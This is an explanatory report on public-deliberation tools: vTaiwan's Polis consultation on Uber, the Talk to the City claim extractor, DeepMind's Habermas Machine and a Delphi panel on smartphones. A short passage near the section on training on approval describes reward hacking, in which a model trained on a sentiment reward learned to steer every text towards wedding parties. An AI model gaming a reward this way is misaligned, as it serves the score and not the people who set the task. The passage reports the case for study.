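The insurance demand was fairly specific. It set no minimum amount, but it named a type of policy, and an inspector could check whether a car had one. The statement on fair regulation was much vaguer, and at the August meeting each side took it to support its own position. Uber's representatives cited the votes as support for new rules, arguing that the existing ones did not suit people who shared their own cars. Taiwan Taxi, a large taxi company, said it was unfair that its drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise prices at busy times. The transport ministry denied that taxi drivers were a vested interest, saying anyone qualified could join the trade. Tang pointed out that the phrase might equally describe UberX, and said that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted each other.

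None of the shared statements answered the question in the prompt, whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxis. This was the question that Uber, the taxi companies and the ministry most wanted answered.

Important facts also remained in dispute, including some that lay directly behind the agreed demands:

- **Insurance:** Uber told the meeting that it gave passengers NT$20 million of extra protection. A participant asked several times for the insurer's name and a copy of the policy, and an Uber representative replied that he did not normally carry it around. Uber's adviser promised to send it to a minister's office. In December 2016 the ministry said that it had still not seen the details of Uber's policies, as the Taipei Times (2016) reported.
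- **Tax:** Uber said at the meeting that it had begun paying taxes in Taiwan. Seven months later Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had commissioned vTaiwan, said that it paid none, according to Liao (2016), in *Executive Yuan urges Uber to pay taxes*. In August 2016 Taipei's tax bureau told Reuters that Uber owed back taxes, and the company answered that it was meeting all its obligations.
- **The taxi market:** The ministry said that cities already had more taxis than they needed. Uber's adviser replied that people in Taichung could not find one at peak hours. When a transport economist raised several questions about opening the market, the facilitator said that its effects would be a very important consideration if the process reached the next stage.

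The two groups could agree that Uber *should* insure its passengers and pay tax while disagreeing about whether it already did. They might well have split in a vote on "Uber pays its taxes in Taiwan". vTaiwan avoided that conflict by asking mainly for reactions and proposals, but this left the public without an agreed answer to the factual question.

### From statements to rules

Tang says in another archive.tw interview that when the parties met, the organisers asked each in turn whether it would compromise. According to Shareable, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. Taiwan Taxi offered better service in return for prices that could vary with demand, and an association of taxi drivers was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms.

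In May 2016 the government promised to ratify the points of consensus. Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, lists four:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis could take bookings by app if they did not undercut existing meters.
- Apps would have to show the driver, the car, an estimated fare and a customer rating.
- Operators would have to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

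The four rules on Barry's list are much more precise than most of the statements in the vote. Some reflect requests that participants made there, such as visible licences and a way for customers to rate taxis. But none of the 145 statements that Moats and Tseng translated proposes a rule against undercutting metered fares, so that rule probably came from bargaining in the later meetings rather than from the Polis vote. Passenger insurance, the most specific of the popular demands, is not on Barry's list.

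The agreement did not end the dispute. Tang later said on archive.tw that UberX "did not yet meet these promises" on tax, registration and insurance. In December 2016 parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000, Fortune (2016) reported. The ministry then drafted a rule, widely known as the "Uber clause", that restricted how the company could operate. Uber responded in *Service Continues* that it had "no plans to become a taxi operator". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) complained that the clause put business interests above those of consumers, which is close to what 86% of voters had asked the government to avoid.

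Uber eventually gave way. In a later interview on archive.tw, Tang described it as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare, while other taxis can charge more when demand is high. This outcome fits the shared demands reasonably well, but the government needed several years and some very large fines to reach it.

### The case for the process

Small and colleagues argue that open-ended voting is valuable because it shows how much depends on how a topic is framed. Uber's opponents rejected a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber already had enough regulation, yet both wanted fair rules and insurance. A poll with fixed questions could easily have included only the divisive version of each question and shown deadlock. Some of the shared statements are weaker, in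 this report's sense, than the ones they replaced, but officials could use them.

Tang's aim was modest. In a 2018 conversation with Tseng on archive.tw, Tang said that the first purpose of Polis was to give everyone an overview of the arguments when there were too many comments to read. By that standard the consultation did well. It also put pressure on Uber, which had to face questions about its insurance in front of officials, competitors and a live online audience. The demand for insurance was prescriptive, but it led directly to a factual question that Uber found hard to answer.

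The government had also agreed in advance to act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet do so. Short, separate statements suit this arrangement because a ministry can accept one and reject another. It would be much harder to hold a ministry to a general declaration that innovation and safety both matter.

### vTaiwan's later record

Sources disagree about how often vTaiwan has led to decisions. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) counts thirty issues and says the government has carried out more than 80% of the proposals. Miller reported in 2019 that vTaiwan had set the agenda for 11 laws and regulations, with eight more awaiting a vote. As digital minister, Tang credited it with "half a dozen laws, and regulations" in a Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript. These figures may count different things, since one issue can produce several proposals and a ministry can act on a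 proposal without a new law. The 80% figure also calls for some caution because vTaiwan takes up an issue only if the relevant part of government agrees, which filters out many proposals that officials would have refused.

The process seems to have lost momentum after its first few years. Asked for an update in January 2020, Tang replied in archive.tw's *Interview with Dane Gambrell* (2020) that the number had "not changed much". By then, a network of government officials inspired by vTaiwan had handled 60 cases of its own. Participedia revised its entry in May 2025, but the total is still thirty issues and its latest dated consultation is from 2018.

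## Talk to the City: claims extracted from free text

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, lets people write or speak at whatever length they like, then uses a language model to turn what they said into short claims and arrange them in a report. On Polis, by contrast, people have to fit their views into short statements and vote on other people's. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, known as moda, has used the two tools together. Since nobody votes on the claims in a Talk to the City report, someone still has to ask opposing groups which ones they would both accept.

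### From interviews to claims

Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?*, who helped to develop the tool, describe four steps:

1. A language model reads all the responses and draws up a list of topics and subtopics.
2. Using that list, the model extracts the main claims from each response and files each claim under a subtopic, with the passage it came from.
3. The model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those with equivalent content, keeping all the source passages.
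4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive web page. Readers can go from a claim to the quotation behind it or, in some reports, to a video of the person speaking.

The model chooses the topics before it extracts any claims, so it may leave out a remark that fits none of them. In moda's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a meeting transcript, Deger Turan demonstrated a version that extracts the claims first, groups those with similar meanings, and names the groups last. Nishio notes that versions with completely different algorithms share the tool's name, so a test of one may not apply to another.

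The *tttc-turbo documentation*, which covers one of these versions, describes the claims as "atomic". But whoever creates a report can rewrite the prompt for every step, so a rule requiring atomic claims or forbidding platitudes applies only if the creator keeps it. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) lists the settings that creators have found most useful to change, including the number of topics, the length of quotations and how readily the model merges similar claims. Two organisers could therefore get noticeably different reports from the same interviews. A report usually costs under $10 for about 100 paragraph-long responses, so an organiser could also try several prompts and publish the result they liked best.

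### Frequent claims and agreed claims

Reports sort claims by how often they occur. Suppose the convenor in the invented minimum-wage example asks the same 200 people to write down what they think. Seventy opponents and ten supporters write that a $15 minimum would reduce the number of low-wage jobs, and twelve people mention that the federal minimum hasn't changed since 2009. The claim about jobs would come near the top, although most supporters rejected it when they voted. Few people bother to write down what everyone already knows, so the fact about 2009 would come near the bottom, although about nine in ten people on each side accepted it.

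Sorting by the number of claims also favours people who talk a lot. In a project in Michigan, 2 of the 12 interviewees supplied 155 of the 529 claims, or 29%. A topic that only those two cared about could outrank one that most of the others raised briefly. Reports also show how many people discussed each topic. That count is a better guide to how widespread a concern is, but it doesn't show whether people agreed about it.

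The developers do not present the tool as a substitute for voting. The process card lists validated ways of combining people's preferences, such as voting with identity checks, as outside the tool's scope, but organisers can add votes from elsewhere. The project page *Talk to the City* describes an early report that used data from Polis and let readers filter the arguments by level of consensus. Turan told moda that he was interested in having AI estimate consensus where there were no votes, but acknowledged that this "does compromise human input".

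Members of the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, could vote on proposals for how to run the organisation and give reasons for their votes. Talk to the City then analysed those reasons. Fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those who did gave no reasons, so the report was sparse.

### Looking for the claim that divides people

Audrey Tang told Turan at the moda meeting that the tool would be "just a glorified focus group" if it couldn't find cruxes. A *crux* here is a claim that splits the speakers into two sides. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that writes such claims, and tests it on essays about the future of AI.

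For each subtopic, the model receives the participants' claims with their names attached. It is prompted to write a new, specific statement that would best divide the participants into those who would agree and those who would disagree. It then assigns people to the two groups and explains its reasoning. The participants never see the statement, so the grouping is a prediction of how they would vote.

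Searching for cruxes could preserve content that a cross-group vote removes, such as the statement about jobs in the minimum-wage example. The search would aim to find such statements and report them as disputed, so a reader would at least learn that the two sides disagree about jobs.

The prototype records 0.5 if a speaker agrees with a crux, 1 if the speaker disagrees and 0 if the speaker's view is unknown. These numbers work only as labels, because an average of 0.5 could mean either that everyone agreed or that half disagreed and half never mentioned the subject.

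A second calculation, the *controversy matrix*, compares the cruxes two at a time. For each pair, a speaker scores 0 if they agree with both or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. The pairs with the highest scores are supposed to be those on which opinions diverge most. The table adds up the scores of ten invented speakers for cruxes A and B.

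| Views of ten speakers (invented example) | Total score |
|---|---|
| Five agree with both A and B, and five disagree with both | 0 |
| Nobody has expressed a view on A or B | 5 |
| Five agree only with A, and five agree only with B | 10 |
| All ten agree with A and disagree with B | 10 |

The matrix measures whether each person answers the two cruxes differently, not whether people disagree with one another. Two opposed camps score 0 if each person gives the same answer to both cruxes, which is lower than the score for a subject nobody mentioned, while a unanimous group can get the maximum. Unanimity should be rare, since the model writes each crux to split the speakers. Unknown views are a more practical problem, because some of the less popular subtopics in the test had two speakers or fewer. The prototype also shows how many speakers are on each side of a crux, and that count is probably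 more useful than the matrix score.

Some cruxes also combine more than one claim. One was that AI development will lead to superhuman intelligence that "surpasses human control and understanding". Someone who expects AI that people can control but not understand would agree with only part of this, but the model would still have to put that person on one side or record no view.

### What a link to a quotation guarantees

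One of the essays was by Katja Grace, who researches risks from AI. The prototype put her on an unexpected side of a crux because it had attributed to her the claim that working on AI capabilities is "crucial for learning and contributing to AI alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The quotation behind the claim was real, but it came from a list of other people's opinions that Grace was responding to.

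The claim was also stronger than its source. The quoted passage called capabilities work "so helpful" for learning, and the model changed this to "crucial". Someone who did hold the original view might not have accepted the new wording.

A reader can follow the link to the source to confirm that the words are there and to investigate a surprising result, which is how the prototype's developer found the mistake. But the link can't confirm that the speaker held the view, and both the claim and the quotation would look plausible to anyone who did not open the full essay. The error breaks the rule in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a claim should keep its original meaning in context. Sarcasm in speech creates a similar problem because, as Tang pointed out to Turan, a transcript loses the cues that reveal it.

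Common automatic tests might miss errors like this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applied two standard measures of summary quality, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, to summaries of a made-up debate. Both scores fell more when a summary paraphrased the debate than when it omitted a speaker or attributed a statement to the wrong person. Scoring the summary separately for each speaker corrected this. A similar test of Talk to the City would need to compare each person's claims with everything that person said, not just with the passages the model quoted.

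Even a correct quotation establishes only that someone said something. Like Polis, the tool does not check whether it is true.

### Breadth, merging and lost detail

Free text lets participants raise subjects that the organiser did not think to ask about. In late 2023, Taiwan's AI Assembly held five workshops on subjects such as medical data and education. More than 400 people took part, and the organisers collected over 2,000 opinions. The report covered the planned subjects and had separate categories for concerns about society and culture that had come up in several workshops. Polis participants can raise new subjects too, but only in short statements, usually without giving reasons. In interviews, users told moda and the institute that the report conveyed context and nuance better than earlier tools did. This is weak evidence, because the interviewers were the tool's developers and sponsors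 and they spoke to only a handful of users.

The AI Assembly report was also long, and many topics had the maximum of ten subtopics or close to it. When Turan and McKenzie asked for fewer topics, they found that the model tended to merge ideas that only partly overlapped. One version contained the claim that technology "may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital". One participant behind this claim had asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for *patients*, and another had asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who *accompany* patients. Neither had mentioned how often caregivers visit, and the model had turned their questions into a prediction.

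This loss differs from weakening because the merged claim is no vaguer than its sources but is about something else. A reader who sees only the claim would think that two people had made the same point. The attached quotations do help in this case, since anyone who reads them can see the mismatch.

In moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Tang defended some rewording as a way to connect opposing sides. Tang said that a paraphrase its original speaker can "barely live with" may be what reaches the other side, and that building such bridges necessarily involves some misrepresentation. That may be a good way to draft a proposal, but in a report of what people think, a softened claim could make two groups seem closer than they are. Neither side has approved the wording of the claims in Talk to the City, whereas on Polis the other side votes on the actual wording.

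The clearest case of deletion comes from the Michigan project, where the institute worked with Silent Cry, a non-profit that serves formerly incarcerated people. One woman described being unable to find housing after prison despite doing everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets, and repaired it over several years until the owner signed it over to her. Early versions of the report reduced the housing stories to the claim that "there needs to be better access to housing", and none of the versions quoted her story in support. Almost anyone could agree with that claim, and it doesn't explain why housing is hard to find after prison. No one was negotiating the wording, so summarising alone can produce the blandness that people usually blame on compromise.

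Unusual views may be especially easy to lose in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 opinions at a time to summarise and asked their writers whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model represented the self-described minority views less well than the rest. Talk to the City may do better than a single summary because it can list a rare claim separately. But it sorts by frequency, so a reader who stops after the first few topics could still miss most of the rare claims.

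### How accurate is the extraction?

In the most detailed check, also from Michigan, the 12 participants reviewed 529 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from about eight hours of interviews recorded in 2023. They flagged 26 claims (4.91%). They marked seven (1.3% of all claims) as inaccurate and four as being under the wrong topic. The other 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. Turan and McKenzie report that GPT-4 did not invent any claims.

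The result is encouraging, but the participants checked only the claims on the list and did not look for missing ones, so the missing story about the abandoned house does not count as an error in these figures. Six of the twelve people flagged nothing, while one flagged 13.5% of the claims, which may partly reflect how carefully each person read. The process card gives a less favourable figure for the tool's reports up to May 2024, in which up to 10% of claims either repeated another claim or appeared under the wrong topic.

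No evaluation of the tool's extraction accuracy appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A new test should also measure how many important points the model leaves out, which the Michigan review did not do.

Few large consultations could repeat that review, because it requires going back to every participant. *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio* (Nishio, 2024) describes a trial that produced 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people's public comments to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs about AI and copyright. Takahiro Anno used the tool in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. According to Nishio's *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, people who looked at the campaign's map of opinions had nowhere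 to discuss it or add their own views.

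## The Habermas Machine, and whether vague wording wins agreement

Like Talk to the City, the Habermas Machine starts from what people write in their own words, but it then produces a single paragraph for the whole group to approve. If seeking approval makes texts vague, the effect should appear here, because one text has to satisfy people who disagree. Google DeepMind built the system and tested it on adults in the United Kingdom in 2023. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

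### How the system writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
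2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model, called a reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software combined the predictions in a simulated election and kept the winner. It repeated the drafting and the election until it had several winners, typically four.
4. Participants rated and ranked these statements, and their real votes chose one.
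5. Participants wrote critiques of the chosen statement. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements, which participants ranked in the same way.
6. Participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win strong endorsement, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

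### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. Mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters also found them clearer and more informative. But the mediators were not professionals, and this test had no round of critiques.

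In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favour a text just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that was not given the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

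People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage who disagreed with a position from the percentage who agreed, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, although the statistical evidence for that shift was marginal. Views on Brexit did not change.

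The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If participants hold a false belief, it can end up in the group statement.

### What survives of people's opinions

The outside raters compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, who were also trying to win approval. Both could have left out much of what participants wrote. An example from an earlier version of the system lets a reader check. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, show three people's opinions on whether to lower speed limits:

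- One was happy with the higher limits but wanted lower ones in some built-up areas, with better enforcement.
- Another wanted lower limits because they would reduce pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths without making journeys much longer.
- A third thought that the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions near schools.

According to the model's statement, the current limits are appropriate, and there should be stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

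A council could act on the call for enforcement near schools, so the statement is not a platitude. But it leaves out lowering any limits, which two of the three people wanted in at least some places. It also omits the claim about deaths and adds education, which nobody had asked for. The main problem is the missing content, since what remains is fairly clear.

The statements did depend on what the group had written. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two people's opinions without telling them. Those people agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality about the same. If the model had been writing platitudes that suit everyone, leaving someone out would have made no difference.

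Approval of a whole text also does not show which of its claims people accept. Dong and colleagues reproduce a statement that the Habermas Machine wrote for the citizens' assembly. It says Britain should try to reduce its prison population and recommends community punishment and rehabilitation, but allows that the country may need to build more prisons. It also claims that there is much evidence that prison can harm prisoners without benefiting anyone else. A participant could approve the text for its recommendations while doubting that claim. On Polis, participants could have voted on the claim separately. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, not because they agree with all of it.

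Larger groups could make the loss of content worse. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from them might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". One of their suggestions is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the statements from every round, which would make deletions easier to spot, though each extra round would also be another opportunity to delete something.

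### Majority rule and the proportional veto

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others by a majority wins. The designers chose this method because nearly identical statements do not split the vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the rule is "inherently majoritarian". If three members of a group of five rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last.

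In practice, minorities had more influence than this example suggests. Tessler and colleagues converted the opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and used these to estimate how much each side had contributed to the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques seem to have given dissenters more than their proportional share of influence. Chooi and colleagues reply that this is only an average and does not protect any particular minority.

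They propose choosing from the *proportional veto core*, the set of statements that no subgroup can block. A subgroup that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 1 − *s* of all the statements. With five people and 16 drafts, one person can block any of their bottom three drafts, because each ranks below at least 13 others. Two people can block a draft if there are at least ten others that they both prefer. In the example above, the two dissenters could therefore block the majority's favourite.

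Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on AI-simulated voters. They scored each winning statement by how far it was from being safe against such vetoes, with 0 as the best score. On abortion, the Schulze method averaged 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a rule based on vetoes and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The Schulze method's score was about ten times the veto rule's, but both were close to zero, so the main reason to change the rule is to have a guarantee for the rare group in which a majority would override everyone else.

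The proportional veto does not reward informative statements either. It could even favour bland ones, if a specific proposal is more likely than a platitude to be among someone's least favourite drafts. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) studies the stricter rule used at Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any voting country can block a proposal. Its model describes a loss of ambition rather than clarity, because the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how demanding it can be. In its sample of papers submitted to the meetings, countries immediately adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements but only 38% of proposals for new ones.

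### Measuring ambiguity by what a text permits

Dong and colleagues tested directly whether unclear wording wins support. One of them, Michiel Bakker, also worked on the Habermas Machine. Their measure of clarity applies to prescriptive texts such as laws, policies and recommendations. It is based on whether people agree about how a text applies to concrete cases, rather than on whether the text sounds vague.

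Each rater answers two questions about a case: whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. A rater who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" counts as 1, and one who gives the opposite answers counts as 0. A rater who answers yes to both or no to both counts as 0.5. If *x* is the average for all raters, the ambiguity score for that case is

4*x*(1 − *x*)

The score is 0 when all raters give the same clear answer and 1 when *x* is 0.5. The text's overall ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

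This example uses two university speech policies that Dong and colleagues wrote and two real incidents from their study, but the ratings are invented. One policy prohibits expression that undermines people's dignity, and the other prohibits serious threats of violence. In the incidents, a professor displayed a pro-police flag on his office door, and an instructor added the word "nonviolently" to a loyalty oath. Raters judge whether a policy permits each act (scored 1), prohibits it (0), or neither permits nor prohibits it (0.5). Under the dignity policy, six of ten raters think the flag is permitted, two think it is prohibited, and two think the policy does neither, so the average is (6 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.7. For the oath, nine think it is permitted and one thinks the policy does neither, which gives 0.95. Under the threats policy, all ten agree that both are permitted.

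| Policy | Score for the flag | Score for the oath | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expression that undermines dignity | 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84 | 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19 | 0.52 |
| No serious threats of violence | 4 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

A text can sound precise and still be ambiguous in this sense. Dong and colleagues created 20 policies about Australia's head of state. Half sounded vague but were meant to be easy to apply consistently, and half sounded concrete but depended on terms that the two sides understood differently. The measure separated the two kinds correctly. When the researchers asked AI models to rate the policies' ambiguity directly, the models ranked them in nearly the opposite order.

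The measure also does not show how much a text says, so an almost empty statement could count as perfectly unambiguous. For example, if every rater thinks that "We should build a better future" is compatible with every proposal, then *x* is 1 and the ambiguity score is 0.

### Ambiguous texts did not win more support

Dong and colleagues used AI models instead of human raters to score hundreds of statements. GPT-5 invented the cases and described 30 people with competing interests in the subject. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions as each of those people would.

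The researchers analysed four Polis conversations. One was the vTaiwan consultation on Uber, and the other three, on consumption, housing and energy, came from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. Polis had found two main opinion groups in each conversation, and the researchers measured cross-group support as Remesh does, by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. They found no significant association between ambiguity and support in any conversation. In the energy conversation, a further analysis based on rankings suggested that ambiguous statements did somewhat worse, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 when the minimum share of each group required to have voted was set between 10% and 40%.

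Dong and colleagues also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly for ambiguity, and looked at groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal. The more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed changed only modestly. They conclude that ambiguity reduced supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. This is plausible, but their graph combines everyone's ratings, so it does not show how the original opponents responded.

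They suggest that an ambiguous statement may not reassure either side about what would happen in practice. In the minimum-wage dispute, for example, an opponent might accept a $12 minimum but reject "a fair minimum wage", because that could mean $25.

### What the test could have missed

Dong and colleagues compared the simulated ratings with human ones for only 20 policies, all about speech at American universities. The correlation was a moderate 0.48. They had no human ratings for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements, and the Polis statements were machine translations from Chinese and German.

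An inaccurate measure makes a real relationship look weaker. If the true correlation between ambiguity and cross-group support were 0.3, and the measure's errors were unrelated to support, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14. With between 63 and 133 statements, the four Polis analyses could reliably distinguish a correlation from chance only if it was above roughly 0.17 to 0.25. The results count against a strong advantage for ambiguous wording, but the analyses could have missed a modest one.

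The data are also observational. Statements differ in length and tone as well as ambiguity, and the analysis did not correct for length or tone. An experiment could give similar groups a clear and an ambiguous version of the same proposal.

The researchers scored only the winning statements from the Habermas Machine. If ambiguous drafts usually beat clear ones, most winners would be fairly ambiguous, and comparing them with one another would not reveal that ambiguity had helped them win. The public data include the losing statements that participants ranked, so researchers could compare winners and losers within the same group. They would still miss any drafts that the simulated election had already rejected.

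Finally, the test does not cover factual statements. Dong and colleagues removed 27 statements from the Uber data, including the claim that UberX is on average better than taxis, because they described something without proposing anything. Such statements do not permit or prohibit anything, so the measure cannot score them. The study therefore cannot show whether weak factual claims, such as "The sharing economy can reduce waste", win agreement *because* they are weak.

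These results weaken the idea that people favor vague wording when they vote on proposals. They do not show that seeking approval preserves content, because a text can stay clear while losing important claims, as the speed-limit statement did.

### Choosing among drafts and training on approval

The Habermas Machine uses predicted approval to choose among drafts. To train the model that writes the drafts, the developers used statements that participants had rated high in *quality*. In the 2022 version, Bakker and colleagues deliberately avoided selecting these statements by agreement, because they wanted the drafts to express a range of positions.

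Choosing among 16 drafts limits how far approval can change the writing. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is an empty platitude that the reward model scores very highly. The chance that at least one such draft appears among 16 is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If developers instead trained the writing model by reinforcement learning on the same scores, it could eventually produce such platitudes most of the time.

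*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an extreme example from OpenAI, where researchers trained a language model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

Human voters provide a further check that such training can lack. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments read the statements themselves, and they could rank a bland one last and object to it in their critiques. During reinforcement learning, a reward model usually scores the outputs instead of people. If it scores a certain kind of wording too highly, the writing model can learn to produce that wording before any person sees the result.

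Training on a reward can make text less vague. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral dilemmas with a reward that favoured words of obligation such as "must". The model shifted from exploring questions to giving blunt verdicts. Across the features of style measured, the changes correlated at 0.61 with what the reward favoured.

The effect of training on approval may therefore depend on how developers turn approval into a score. In Dong and colleagues' data, ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings, but ambiguity hardly changed how many people disagreed. A reward based on average ratings would score ambiguous wording slightly lower than clear wording, while a reward that only penalised disagreement would score them almost the same.

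## A panel of researchers rates 26 claims about smartphones

*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly how seeking near-unanimous approval can change factual statements, which Dong and colleagues had to leave out of their test of vague wording. More than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines assessed 26 claims about smartphones and teenagers, and the organisers published each claim as it stood before and after they sought that approval.

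The claims come from *The Anxious Generation* (2024), a bestseller in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that phones and social media have driven a decline in young people's mental health. Other researchers think the effects are small or the evidence inconclusive. Jay Van Bavel, one of the organisers, told Thompson (2025), in *What Experts Really Think About Smartphones and Mental Health*, that Valerio Capraro first suggested inviting Haidt onto a panel. Van Bavel replied that they should invite Haidt's critics too, and warned that it would be "really stressful".

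All 26 claims are factual. Even the three about policy are predictions that a measure would improve mental health, not recommendations to adopt it.

### Four surveys and two different questions

The organisers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers and comments, which they can respond to in the next. Delphi panels usually keep answers anonymous so that members do not defer to a famous colleague. In this panel, experts could withhold their names, but the organisers offered participants authorship of the paper.

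1. In Survey 1, the experts marked each claim "probably true" or "probably false", or said they had no idea. They also described the evidence they knew of and could suggest studies. Each claim received about 110 answers on average.
2. A review team led by Capraro turned the answers into 26 draft statements, each three to five paragraphs long.
3. In Surveys 2 and 3, the experts rated how accurately each draft described the current state of knowledge. The team answered every critical comment with a revision or a rebuttal, and let participants in the next survey see both.
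4. In Survey 4, the experts rated the final texts. The team made no more revisions, but it printed any criticism that cited evidence beside the conclusion it concerned.

A statement's approval rate was the share of experts who rated it "accurate" or "somewhat accurate", excluding those who answered "I don't know". The organisers planned to stop revising a statement early only if approval reached 100%.

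After the first survey, the panel was asked to rate texts describing the evidence for each claim, instead of the claims themselves. Someone who believes that social media makes girls perfectionists and someone who doubts it can both approve a text that calls the evidence weak. The panel never voted on the original claims again, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their mind about them. Some experts misunderstood and rated the claims in Survey 2, so the organisers explained the difference again in Survey 3.

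The final ratings were also less narrow than the list of 26 claims suggests. Each rating covered several paragraphs, but most readers will see only the one-sentence conclusion.

### The wording before and after

The table follows four claims from the first survey to the last.

| Original claim | "Probably true" (Survey 1) | Final conclusion | Approval (Survey 4) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
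| "Heavy daily use of smartphones and social media can cause sleep deprivation." | More than half | Heavy use "can cause some sleep problems", but how far it causes sleep deprivation is unclear. | 97.6% | Kept the cause, weakened the effect |
| "Social media increases perfectionism among adolescent girls." | More than half | "Social media may be associated with perfectionism among girls." | 96.9% | Dropped the cause |
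| "Heavy daily use of smartphones and social media can cause social deprivation." | 67% (17% "probably false") | The strength and "even the direction" of any causal link probably depend on individual and social factors. | 96.7% | Weakened, direction left open |
| A legal minimum age of 16 for social media accounts would benefit adolescents' mental health overall. | More than 56% (under 21% "probably false") | The evidence is "insufficient to support or challenge" the claim. | 93.7% | Replaced by a statement about the evidence |

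The two surveys contained different questions, so the rise from one percentage to the other does not measure persuasion. All 26 final statements received at least 92% approval, whether they endorsed a claim or said that nobody knew, so readers can learn very little about phones from the approval rates alone.

Sixteen of the original claims were causal, but only three of the final conclusions still say plainly that one thing can cause another. Of those three, only the one about sleep problems mentions phones. The other two say that chronic sleep deprivation and chronic social deprivation can harm mental health.

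Claims about trends received more support. In Survey 4, 99.2% approved the statement that there is evidence of a decline in American adolescents' mental health over two decades. On the claim about the Nordic countries, 52% had answered "don't know" in Survey 1, but 97 people later rated a revised statement and 95 of them approved it. The revised statement is more cautious, referring to "some" evidence in "some" countries, but many of the experts seem to have learned something new from the review.

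Revision could also add content. One original claim was that girls use visual platforms such as TikTok and Instagram more than boys do. The final version keeps this claim, with "some evidence" behind it, and adds that boys use other visual platforms, such as YouTube, more. That is a better description than the original, and 99.1% approved it.

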